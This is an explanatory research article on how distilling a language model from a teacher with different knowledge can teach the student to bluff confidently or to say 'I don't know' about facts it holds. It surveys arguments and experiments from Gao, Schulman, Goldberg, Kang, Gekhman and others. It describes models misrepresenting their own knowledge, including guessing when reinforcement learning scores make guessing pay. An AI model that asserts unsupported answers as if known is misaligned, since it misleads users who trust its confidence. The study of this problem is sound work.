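# Teacher–student knowledge mismatch and learned bluffing in distilled language models

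## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Developers often train one language model, the student, to reproduce the written answers of another, the teacher. This practice is called distillation. The two models seldom know the same things, and the knowledge mismatch between them consists of the questions that one can answer and the other cannot. According to an argument that dates from about 2021, this mismatch makes the student unreliable about what it knows, even if all the teacher's answers were true and honest.

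Suppose a small student model is trained on text that ends in 2016, so it has no information about the 2018 film *Solo*, while its teacher is trained on later text. The student's new training examples include two questions answered by the teacher. The first asks for the title of the Star Wars film about Han Solo, and the teacher correctly answers "Solo". The second asks where the Breeders' Cup, a horse-racing event, took place in 1988. The student has the answer stored (Churchill Downs), but the teacher does not and truthfully answers "I don't know". Although both of the teacher's answers are truthful, training the student to reproduce them pushes it to name a film it has no record of and to say it doesn't know a fact it has stored.

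### The terms

Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model learns many facts this way, but it does not yet answer questions reliably. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explained in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) that a pre-trained model may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in ordinary writing.

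Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now it trains on prompts paired with the answers the developers want, written by people or by another model. In 2023, training on another model's answers became a popular way to build chatbots. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) lists Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala among the models whose makers used this method to try to reproduce the general behaviour of commercial systems. Researchers who work on agents call this kind of training behaviour cloning. The system learns to act as a demonstrator acted, and its actions are not scored on whether they suit its own situation.

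A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so it is not always clear whether it knows a fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a model each question with ten different sets of worked examples placed before it in the prompt. For each set, they collected one answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, and sixteen more by sampling with some randomness. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, and as highly known if the most-likely-token answer was correct for all ten sets. For PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, 36% of the facts in their question set were unknown, 24% were highly known, and the other 40% fell in between. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, used a single attempt per question. Knowing a fact therefore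 means producing the right answer reliably over repeated attempts, but each experiment sets its own threshold, so the same fact can count as known in one experiment and not in another.

A model abstains when it writes "I don't know" or declines to answer for lack of knowledge. Wei, Yang and colleagues argue in *TruthRL* (2025) that truthfulness requires abstention as well as accuracy. A related property is calibration. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes calibration as requiring that a predictor's probabilities work as accurate confidences in its own predictions. Prose can also express confidence without numbers. An unhedged answer such as "Solo" signals near-certainty, while "I don't know" signals the lack of it. A student that learns to reproduce the teacher's words therefore also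 learns to reproduce the confidence they express, though the text does not record that this confidence was the teacher's.

Bluffing here means answering as if one knew when one does not. Withholding means writing "I don't know" to a question one can answer. Goldberg calls bluffing lying, and puts the word in quotation marks for part of his post, but the argument does not require a model to intend to deceive.

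### The premises

The argument that a less informed student learns to bluff goes as follows.

1. The teacher answers when it knows, and answers truly; when it does not know, it abstains.
2. Supervised fine-tuning scores the student only on how well it reproduces the teacher's text. Whether the student knew the answer does not enter the score.
3. The teacher knows the answers to some of the training questions, and the student does not.
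4. The student generalises. It takes from the examples a way of responding to similar questions, beyond the particular answers it may memorise.
5. So the student learns to answer similar questions with the teacher's confidence, including those to which it does not know the answer.

For a student that knows more than its teacher, the mismatch runs the other way.

1. The teacher truthfully writes "I don't know" to some questions that the student can answer.
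2. Fine-tuning scores the student on reproducing those words, whatever it has stored.
3. The student generalises from these examples to similar questions.
4. So the student learns to write "I don't know" to questions it can answer.

The argument depends mostly on how the student generalises. The developers want it to learn a rule such as "answer if the fact is stored, abstain if it is not". Every mismatched example is evidence against that rule. The *Solo* example trains the student to answer without the fact, and the Breeders' Cup example trains it to abstain despite having the fact. But a handful of counterexamples among thousands of fitting ones may do little harm, because the desired rule still fits nearly all the data and the student can memorise the exceptions. The premises establish the direction of the effect, but not its size or which questions count as similar. A student might answer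 too readily about film titles but stay careful about medicine.

Goldberg distinguishes tasks whose answer lies in a supplied text (a summary, a translation), creative tasks, and questions that the model must answer from its own stored knowledge. He argues that only the last kind raises the problem. A student summarising an article is given the same article as the teacher, so it doesn't need to know what the teacher knows.

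### Gao, Schulman and Goldberg

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, set out the general version of the argument in 2021 in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a post on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In his version, the model copies human experts, who may know more or less than it does. A human with more common sense than the model rarely needs to stop and ask, so the model learns to ask just as rarely, although it needs to ask more often. Instead, it in effect guesses the missing information and acts as confidently as if it had observed it.

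Gao's main worry is that this failure is silent. Developers could try to put everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt, but people leave much of what they know unstated in any exchange, and nothing alerts the developers if they forget something. The model just guesses at what is missing. When a model instead knows more than its demonstrator, it gathers information it does not need and then discards it, so its decision is as poor as the human's. Gao considers this generally less dangerous, though it wastes resources and can make a model look less capable than it is. The same model can have both problems in different subjects.

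The mismatch can also be in skill. In another of Gao's examples, a model has the same information as the human but is better or worse at mental arithmetic. It learns to use a calculator as often as the human does, which is too often or not often enough for the model. Gao also expected the problem to persist in superhuman systems, because the training objective rewards imitating the demonstrator however skilled the model is. The post makes an argument but contains no experiment. Gao cites fabrications by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 as real instances, but those have several possible causes, so they don't show that the mismatch was responsible.

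A comment under the post mentions two related works. One of them, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's play but isn't told where the prize is, so it correctly gives each box a probability of one half and picks at random. Once it has picked, however, it predicts the prize with certainty, because in the records the opened box always held the prize. The true chance is still one half. The model has treated its own blind choice as an expert's informed one. A language model that invents a film title and then describes the film is in much the same position.

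The other work, alignment researcher Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, deals with differences in ability. A human shows a robot how to stack blocks, succeeding 95% of the time in about three seconds and otherwise knocking the pile over. The robot can stack the blocks too, but needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over almost exactly as the human does. By several natural measures of likeness, the robot's best imitation is therefore to fail every time. The user wanted it to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the human never demonstrated. The student in the *Solo* case has a similar problem. It should write "I don't know", but a teacher who knows the film never gives that answer to the question.

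John Schulman (2023), a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the argument to a much larger audience in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, whose video dates from 20 April 2023. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared what a pre-trained network has stored to a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on this graph and outputs words. If the question in an example is "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the answer is already in the graph, the network learns to output a fact it has already stored, which is the desired behaviour. The *Solo* question also comes from Schulman. If the film's title is not in the graph, the function that fits the example is one that gives an answer anyway.

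Schulman extended this argument to models trained on other models' answers, using Alpaca as the example. He predicted that a smaller network with a smaller knowledge graph would learn from ChatGPT's output to follow instructions, but would also learn to hallucinate more often (to state made-up things as fact).

According to The Decoder's summary, Schulman attributes withholding to training on "incorrect answers". If that were the whole cause, a truthful teacher could not produce it. Wee and Baghdadi's version is more careful. In their example, the person writing the training data does not know who succeeded Joe Biden as president and writes "I don't know", while the model has the name stored. That answer is true for the writer and incorrect only in that it does not match what the model has stored. A journalist's paraphrase could easily have lost this distinction.

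Goldberg describes his post, also from April 2023, as a restatement of the first half of Schulman's talk with some additions. In his account, if the model knows the answer, fine-tuning strengthens the link between the question and a fact already there. If it does not, the model either memorises that one question–answer pair, which is harmless but of little use, or generalises and learns to make things up. Developers cannot simply drop the harmful examples, he argues, because they do not know what the model knows. Goldberg says that this argument "provably holds", which is too strong. His reasoning shows that the model learns to fabricate if it generalises from such examples, but only experiments can show how often it does generalise from them.

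Goldberg then applies the argument to distillation. OpenAI had worked hard to get its models to abstain when they lacked an answer. A student that copies their text learns to answer and abstain in a way that fits OpenAI's model, but the student's own base model probably knows a different set of facts. Goldberg writes that such a student "will be encouraged" to make up facts and "may" learn to abstain where it does know the answer. He states the second effect with less certainty. Both he and Schulman saw the argument as a reason to use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives scores for them.

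In the comments, one reader suspected that the argument works only if fine-tuning leaves the stored facts unchanged. Training that adjusts all of the network's weights could add facts about *Solo*, and the student would then know the film. That is possible, but the argument concerns the next unfamiliar film, about which the training set contains nothing. Another reader cited a figure from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper in which models hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than the base models did, and less than models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. A third replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and appeared only in the largest model. The comparison with the base models still stands, but it counts against Goldberg only to the extent that it covers questions answered from memory, since he exempts tasks where the answer is in the prompt. The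 second reader's broader complaint was fair, because in April 2023 nobody in the discussion had produced a direct test of the argument.

A year later, Gekhman and colleagues called the idea a "common conjecture", citing Gao, Schulman and Goldberg among its sources, and Wee and Baghdadi named it the knowledge mismatch hypothesis. The idea is still in use. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) attributes hallucinations from supervised fine-tuning to a mismatch between the claims in the training answers and the base model's knowledge, and suggests that this may be a distinct source of error that standard training recipes do not always address.

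### Wrong teachers, bluffing teachers and honest ones

A student can state falsehoods for reasons unrelated to this argument, the simplest being that its teacher is wrong. If the teacher has wrongly learned that the Han Solo film is *Rogue One* and writes so, the student learns the same error. Wee and Baghdadi list inaccurate data as a well-known cause of hallucination, separate from mismatch, and the remedy is to correct the data.

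A teacher may also bluff. Suppose it has never encountered the film either and guesses "Solo" from the character's name. The answer is correct, so a fact-checker would pass it, but over many questions the student will copy the teacher's habit of guessing, along with the errors it produces.

The argument concerns a teacher that answers truthfully and does not bluff. It knows the film, so it writes "Solo", and it abstains when it does not know an answer. Its "Solo" is an honest report, meaning a statement that matches the speaker's own knowledge. A student that has no record of the film is bluffing if it writes "Solo", even though the answer may be right. The fault is the mismatch between the teacher's answers and the student's knowledge, so checking the training answers for truth or the teacher for honesty will not find it.

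Language models also fabricate for reasons that don't involve a teacher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the objectives used in training language models would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. A student will therefore make some things up regardless of what its teacher knew, so a raw count of its false answers is a poor measure of mismatch. The effect of mismatch is clearer when the student is compared with the same student fine-tuned on answers that match its own knowledge.

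## Why would copying true answers teach a model to make things up?

During supervised fine-tuning, the student assigns a probability to the teacher's text. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss is larger when the probability is lower. Training adjusts the student to minimize the average loss.

Suppose the student has no answers stored for a group of questions and can't tell them apart. The teacher answered 82% of them and truthfully abstained on the other 18%. The student has to answer them all with the same probability, and its average loss is lowest when that probability is 82%. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is then about 0.68 bits per question, counting only the choice between answering and abstaining. An honest student would abstain on the whole group, but if it did so with 99% probability, its average loss would be about 5.5 bits, eight times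 as high. Training therefore pushes the student away from honesty, although every answer it copies is true.

### The average over what the student cannot see

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result for software agents that copy a better-informed teacher. The student with the lowest loss reproduces the teacher's average behaviour across all the situations the student can't tell apart.

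1. Sort the training situations into groups that look the same to the student. The student must respond identically throughout a group, so its loss there depends only on the teacher's average behaviour in that group.
2. By a standard result called Gibbs' inequality, the loss against a fixed set of probabilities is lowest when the student's own probabilities equal them. The student's best choice is therefore the teacher's average.

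The proof assumes that the student can represent any such average. It doesn't depend on whether the teacher's answers are true, so true answers don't prevent the student from learning to bluff.

Gao's claim that a copying model in effect guesses the missing information, and then acts as if it had observed it, follows from the same average. Write *h* for the hidden fact and *a* for the response. The student's probabilities are then

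P(a) = Σ P(h) × P(a | h), summed over every possible h.

Suppose the student first drew a value of *h* at random, according to how likely each value is given the student's information, and then responded as the teacher would if that value were true. Its responses would have these same probabilities. The equivalence concerns only outputs, so the student need not carry out these steps internally.

In the *Solo* case, the hidden fact is the film's title. Suppose the character's name leads the student to give "Solo" a 30% chance and to divide the other 70% among other titles. A teacher who knew the title would write it without hedging, so the student will also write a title without hedging, choosing "Solo" 30% of the time and another title 70% of the time. Asking repeatedly would reveal the student's uncertainty because its answers would vary, but a user who asks once sees a single confident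 title.

Ortega and colleagues point out that this procedure is Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random and acts as if it were true. The method makes sense for a gambler who can learn from the result and play again. But a user who asks for a film title usually asks once, and the student doesn't find out whether its answer was right.

The student is also well calibrated about whether the teacher will answer. It gives this an 82% chance, and the teacher answers 82% of the time. The student's predictions of the teacher's words are misleading only when people read them as reports of the student's own knowledge.

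### A hundred questions

A small example shows the size of the effect. The teacher is honest and answers a question exactly when it knows the answer. The student can detect whether it has an answer stored, but nothing else about a question helps it predict what the teacher will do. Fine-tuning brings the student to the lowest possible loss, and it then receives 100 new questions in the same mix. The table gives the average number of faults for three possible mixes under two ways of choosing a response.

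| Mix | Both know | Only teacher knows | Only student knows | Neither knows | Faults if the student samples | Faults if it takes the likelier act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 49 | 41 | 1 | 9 | 41 bluffs, 1 withheld | 50 bluffs, 0 withheld |
| (b) | 49 | 1 | 41 | 9 | 1 bluff, 41 withheld | none |
| (c) | 56 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 14 bluffs, 14 withheld | none |

In (a), the teacher can answer 90 questions and the student 50. Of the 50 questions the student can't answer, the teacher can answer 41 (the 82% used above). If the student samples, meaning it picks each response with the probability it assigns to that response, it bluffs on an average of 41 of these 50. This average matches the number of questions only the teacher can answer, but the bluffs can fall on any of the 50 because the student can't distinguish the questions the teacher could answer from the rest.

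Mix (b) reverses the roles. The student hardly bluffs, but it withholds about 46% of the 90 answers it knows, because the teacher abstained on 41 of them.

In (c), the teacher and the student know 70 answers each, so a developer would see no difference in their test scores. The student still bluffs 14 times and withholds 14 times because the two sets of 70 only partly overlap. Equal ability is therefore not enough to prevent the fault, and the teacher would have to know the same things as the student.

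### How decoding changes the outcome

Sampling is only one way of decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. Suppose the student instead always does whichever is more likely, answering or abstaining. In (a), it has an 82% probability of answering when it doesn't know, so it bluffs on all 50 of those questions instead of 41. In (b), it answers everything it knows, because the teacher answered 54% of those questions, and abstains on the rest, because the teacher answered only 10% of them. It does the same in (c), where the figures are 80% and 47%. The student is perfectly honest in both (b) and (c), even though its training data contained many mismatched examples.

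Small changes in what the teacher knows could undo this honesty. A student that always takes the likelier act ignores bad examples while they are a minority, but follows them every time once they become even a slight majority. If the teacher in (c) learned two of the 16 answers that neither model had, the 47% would rise to 53%, and the student would bluff on all 30 of its unknown questions. If the teacher in (b) forgot five of the 49 answers that both had, the student would withhold all 90 answers it knows.

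However, language models produce strings of words rather than choosing directly between answering and abstaining, and the most likely string can belong to the less likely act. In (a), abstaining has an 18% probability, and nearly all of it may fall on the single sentence "I don't know". If the student divides the other 82% evenly among ten film titles, each title gets about 8%. A student that always outputs the most likely string will then say "I don't know", even though it has learned that answering is far more likely. For a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer gets at least 41%, so the student bluffs.

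*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) showed that even a perfectly trained model's likeliest output can be a bad one. In one example, a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but the training data sometimes contains one of ten bad outputs instead. The bad outputs must make up more than a third of the data before one of them becomes the likeliest string. A scientific abstract might have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, so one bad example in a trillion is more than enough. Sampling from the model would produce the bad output only once in a trillion attempts.

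They also searched for the most likely output of real models on 1,000 prompts. It was empty for 70.7% of the prompts with the base version of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and for 16% with Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. When base LLaMA's most likely output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer, as one would expect if empty outputs win because probability is spread over many good replies.

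An older chatbot produced the words "I don't know" for much the same reason. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and ranked its candidate replies by likelihood. For "what is your name?", "I don't know" ranked first, well above "My name is Robert" and "My name is John", although only 0.45% of the training sentences contained the phrase. The chatbot had no name, so this example doesn't show how it handled knowledge. But it does mean that when a model always gives its likeliest reply, counting its abstentions can overstate the probability it assigns to abstaining.

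Abstentions that share one wording can also make the student withhold more of the answers it knows. In (b), when the student knows the answer, it has a 54% probability of answering and a 46% probability of abstaining. If it has two equally likely wordings for the answer and only one for "I don't know", each wording of the answer gets 27%, which is less than 46%, and the student withholds all 90 of its answers.

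In practice, a model that does not sample usually picks the most likely token at each step, which may not produce the most likely complete string. The teacher's phrasing can then affect whether the student bluffs. If the teacher's answers all open with "The film is called", the student in (a) gives that opening a probability of 82%, chooses it and then has to supply a title. If the answers are bare titles, the 82% is split among the titles' first tokens, and the "I" of "I don't know" may be the most likely token. Two students with the same knowledge and the same tendency to answer could therefore bluff at very different rates.

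Sampling methods often lie between these extremes. Yoshida and colleagues note that the most widely used methods favour likely tokens over unlikely ones, for example by lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If the student in (a) chose between answering and abstaining in a single step, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise its rate of bluffing on unknown questions from 82% to 95%.

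### Delusions and the imitation gap

The average explains a student's first unsupported statement. The student may then treat that statement as evidence, as in Ortega and colleagues' prize-or-frog game, where the model chooses a box blindly and then takes its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a delusion.

Their correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which in the theory of causation are events that someone sets from outside. An intervention can have effects, but it is not evidence about the causes that would normally have produced it. The model still opens a box at random, but it now assigns a 50% probability to the prize being inside. Similarly, a language model that has written "Solo" would stop treating its own word as evidence that the film has that title. This prevents the later false confidence but not the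 initial bluff, because the model would still have written "Solo" without knowing the title.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gambling game that has five slot machines. The expert knows which machine pays best and picks it 60% of the time. They ran the imitating model for 20 rounds, three times with the correction and three times without. Without the correction, the model tended to repeat its earlier choices and settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. With it, the model tried more machines and moved towards the best one in all three. Three runs of each kind are too few to establish how often the problem occurs.

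For language models, they expect the effect to be small if the text reveals the information the writer had. This fits Goldberg's exemption for summaries and translations, where the source text is in the prompt. They expect a large effect if the text reveals little of that information and the model can't gather more. In that case, neither more data of the same kind nor a more flexible model removes the bias. They also warn against later training a model on its own text as if an informed person had written it, since this would confirm the model's delusions.

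Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between a teacher's behaviour and that of a student that copies it as well as possible. In their simplest example, an agent starts in the middle of a line and must reach a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only a few squares around it. In situations that look the same to the student, the goal is on the left half the time and on the right half the time, so the student learns to step left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. If each end is ten squares away and the student can see one square ahead, this random walk takes an average of 81 steps to bring an end into view. Walking steadily in either direction would take nine. The student never learns to do this because the teacher, who never has to search, gives it no consistent direction to copy.

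Another example from the same paper has a closer counterpart to "I don't know". An agent faces four doors. The first needs a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give a reward of −2. The teacher knows where the large reward is and opens that door. The student doesn't know, so its best choice would be to learn the code and take the smaller, certain reward. Instead it copies the teacher and opens one of the three uncoded doors at random, losing two-thirds of a point on average. In experiments with a ten-digit code, agents trained only by imitation scored −0.59, close to this prediction. The safe door was always available, but the teacher never needed it, just as a teacher that knows the answer to the *Solo* question never needs to abstain.

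The size of the gap depends on how much the teacher's extra information changes what it does. According to *RAIL* (2026), there is no gap if, given what the student sees, the teacher's extra information makes no further difference to its action. A teacher can therefore know much more than its student without causing harm. Weihs and colleagues tested the effect of extra information in a two-dimensional version of the search task, training 25 students for each combination of teacher and student. Students became nearly optimal when their teachers saw exactly as far as they did, but did much worse when their teachers saw even slightly farther. The largest differences in sight did not always produce the worst students.

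### The same result in language models

Recent work on language models has found a similar gap in on-policy self-distillation. In this method, the student writes a solution to a problem, and a second copy of the model, the teacher, supplies the token probabilities that the student learns to match. The teacher also sees privileged context, such as a worked solution, which the student won't have once deployed. This setting suits the question well because teacher and student start from the same network and differ mainly in their prompts.

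Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) proved in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that the student's best choice is again to average the teacher's predictions over the context the student can't see. They also gave a formula for the loss that training can't remove. It equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden context, which measures how much the token reveals about that context to someone who already sees what the student sees. In the 100-question example, the corresponding quantity is the 0.68 bits per unknown question in (a).

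They measured where the hidden worked solution helped by cutting off a student's attempts partway and having the model continue them with and without it. When a model with 1.7 billion parameters continued attempts that had originally failed, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. For attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's advantage was therefore largest on the problems the student could not solve, where copying the teacher's confidence would also do the most damage.

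Hossain and colleagues' result also implies that the student's probabilities are at least as spread out as the teacher's are on average. The student can still sound surer of itself, because the spread concerns which words come next, and each possible continuation can be confident in tone, as with the film titles. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* reports that as the teacher's hidden context becomes richer, its students express less uncertainty and write shorter responses.

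According to the same paper (2026), less expressed uncertainty has coincided with higher accuracy in science questions, tool use and coding, so a drop in hedging is not necessarily a fault.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, measured the problem more directly by counting solutions in which the student asserted an unsupported answer and then built a derivation as if it already knew that answer. Across five model sizes, such cases rose during self-distillation from 13 to 37 per 10,000 outputs, while average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell from about 60% to 53%. When the student, like the teacher, could see a complete solution during training (in its case, its own attempt), the late-stage cases fell by 45%. The researchers conclude that the difference in information is the root cause. The result fits that explanation, but the change also meant that training no longer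 acted directly on the student as it is used, without any solution in view, and this alone might have reduced the damage. The fault was also rare, appearing in well under 1% of outputs.

### Where the argument could fail

The derivation depends on the student treating many questions alike. But the student sees the exact wording of each question, and the teacher's average response to one particular question is just the teacher's answer to it. A student could therefore reach a very low training loss by memorising every pair, "Solo" included, without learning anything about when to answer. Goldberg distinguishes memorising from generalising, and memorising is the harmless case. The 82% figure applies to new questions only if the student has learned a general tendency from the old ones, and the derivation can't show that it will.

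Pre-training can itself lead a model to make things up, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. This weakens an argument from one reader of Goldberg's post, who had objected that fine-tuning can store missing facts. He added that such training is essentially pre-training, which in his view does not teach a model to lie. Judging whether a statement is valid is easier than writing a valid one, and the paper shows that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on a version of that judging task. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pre-trained model will invent at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors and include some "I don't know" responses. A model could avoid this by always abstaining or by only repeating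 its training text, but it would then be a poor model of language.

Fine-tuning could still reduce the harm by storing the missing facts, if it stores them early enough. If the network stores the title "Solo" early in fine-tuning, later passes over the same example will train it to state a fact it has, which is the desired behaviour. If it learns the habit of answering before it stores the title, storing the title later may not prevent the harm.

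The 100-question example also assumes that the student has some internal signal of what it knows. If it has no such signal, or fine-tuning doesn't use it, the student can only copy the teacher's overall rate of answering. In (c) that rate is 70%, so a student that samples its responses would bluff on 21 of the 30 questions it can't answer and withhold on 21 of the 70 it can. It would do the same if the teacher knew the same 70 facts as the student, so matching their knowledge would not fix these errors. They would come from the missing or unused signal. The argument therefore depends on whether language models have a usable signal.

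A student may also use the type of question to decide whether to answer. Goldberg gives the example of a model that learns never to answer questions about people, which he calls a very weak proxy for abstaining when it doesn't know. Even a student that can sense its own knowledge may combine that signal with the topic, and it can then lose the honesty that the likelier act produced in (c). Suppose that 71 of the 100 questions are about films and 29 about horse racing, and that the teacher knows 70 of the film answers and none of the racing ones. The student knows 56 of the film answers and 14 of the racing ones, so the four counts in (c) are unchanged. But the teacher now answers nearly every film question and no racing questions. If the student learns this pattern and takes the likelier act, it bluffs on all 15 film questions that it can't answer and withholds all 14 of its racing answers.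 The more clearly the teacher's knowledge divides by topic, the more easily the student can learn the limits of the teacher's knowledge instead of its own.

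## Does training on facts a model does not know make it fabricate?

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can add to a model's errors by teaching it to bluff on questions it could never answer, or by making it forget facts it already knew. For example, a model has forgotten a fact if it knew where the 1988 Breeders' Cup took place but names the wrong racecourse after fine-tuning. The mismatch argument predicts bluffing, but most of the experiments on unfamiliar facts measured forgetting.

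### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

The most direct evidence on bluffing comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Before fine-tuning, they sampled twelve answers to each question from the model, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and classed a question as unfamiliar if more than six of its answers were wrong.

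They then trained three versions of the model. They trained the first on the correct answer to every question, and the second on correct answers to the familiar questions and "I don't know" for the unfamiliar ones. For the third, they used the same proportion of "I don't know" answers as for the second but assigned them to questions at random.

On new questions, the first two versions mostly answered familiar ones correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the first version gave more wrong answers, while the second wrote "I don't know" more often. The third version's mix of answers and abstentions did not change with familiarity. To learn when to abstain, a student therefore needs to see abstentions on the questions it can't answer, not just many abstentions. A teacher with different knowledge will put some of them on other questions.

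The base model had already given mostly wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions, which is how Kang and colleagues identified them, so the first version's wrong answers don't show that fine-tuning created the habit of bluffing. The experiment does show that the training answers determine whether the habit continues. The model kept bluffing when trained on true answers to unfamiliar questions, and mostly abstained instead when trained to abstain on them.

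Kang and colleagues explain the result by what they call an intelligent "blind guess". When a question is unfamiliar, the model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share among the unfamiliar training examples. This is the average that Weihs and colleagues derived for imitating agents, taken over all unfamiliar questions as one group.

A multiple-choice test gave a sharper check because there are only four possible answers. Kang and colleagues used MMLU, a set of exam questions, and classed a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread over the four letters, and those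 of the model trained on the second approached an even split between B and C. In the 2025 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues report the same pattern on TriviaQA for Mistral 7B, another model from 2023.

Reinforcement learning can also teach bluffing. In one run, Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing could never score worse than abstaining, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When they raised the score for abstaining to 0, answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model had more than a 60% chance of being right. The model then abstained more as questions became less familiar.

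They also found a mismatch in reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. They trained two reward models based on Llama 2 7B to judge biographies and plot summaries, one on texts by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the other on texts by Llama 2 7B itself. An automatic fact-checker labelled both sets of texts. On unfamiliar subjects, the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts gave scores that were far too high. The researchers think this happened because some of those texts contained true statements that Llama 2 could not verify, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores.

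This affected the models trained on the scores. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 47% of the facts in the biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts and to 64% with one trained on Llama 2's own texts. For plot summaries, the corresponding figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

### Errors on facts the model used to know

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a 2023 model, on 6,142 questions covering 12 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a district's capital. They varied the share of facts the model did not already know from zero to 100%, while keeping the number of questions the same.

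The study sorts facts into four levels, which are unknown, weakly known, maybe known and highly known. A fact is "maybe known" if the answer the model gives by always choosing the most likely token is right for some of the ten sets of worked examples but not all. It is "weakly known" if that answer is never right but at least one randomly sampled answer is. In the full question set, 23% of the facts were maybe known and 17% weakly known.

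The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training data. By then it could reproduce most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. If training stopped at that point, removing the unknown examples from the data barely changed accuracy.

Over 50 passes the model learned the unknown examples too, and its accuracy on the test questions fell. The fall was larger when more of the training facts were unknown. It nearly disappeared when Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples and trained for just as long, so the length of training was not the main cause. They summarised the pattern in a linear formula:

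accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned to reproduce, and *U* is the same share for unknown examples. In a training set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown examples should lower accuracy by about 4 points. The measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The model also became worse at answering questions about seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training set, though the effect was less than half as large (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). For example, learning where an obscure place is located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to generate answers with no basis in its knowledge, as Schulman and Goldberg had suggested.

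However, the extra errors were mostly on facts the model had known. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model answered 56% of the highly known test questions correctly, down from 96% at the early stopping point. It was almost always wrong on the unknown test questions at both points. None of the training answers was an abstention, and the model trained on the half-unknown set answered every test question. It was therefore already bluffing whenever it didn't know the answer, and further training couldn't raise that rate. Gekhman and colleagues say in an appendix that differences in test accuracy come mainly from facts the model knew before fine-tuning. They don't try to separate facts that fine-tuning erased from facts the model still stored but failed to produce.

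A smaller experiment in the same paper is relevant to bluffing. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and said "I don't know" to 41. When trained on the true answers instead, it got 43 right and 57 wrong.

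Matching the training answers to the student's knowledge removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also removed seven correct ones. The four-level sorting classed only 33 of every 100 test questions as unknown, so at least eight of the 41 abstentions were on questions where the model had some knowledge of the answer.

### Training that preserves the old facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the usual reading of these results. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the 2024 design with three models from 2024 (Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They trained the models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts that the base model had answered correctly every time under 20 different prompts.

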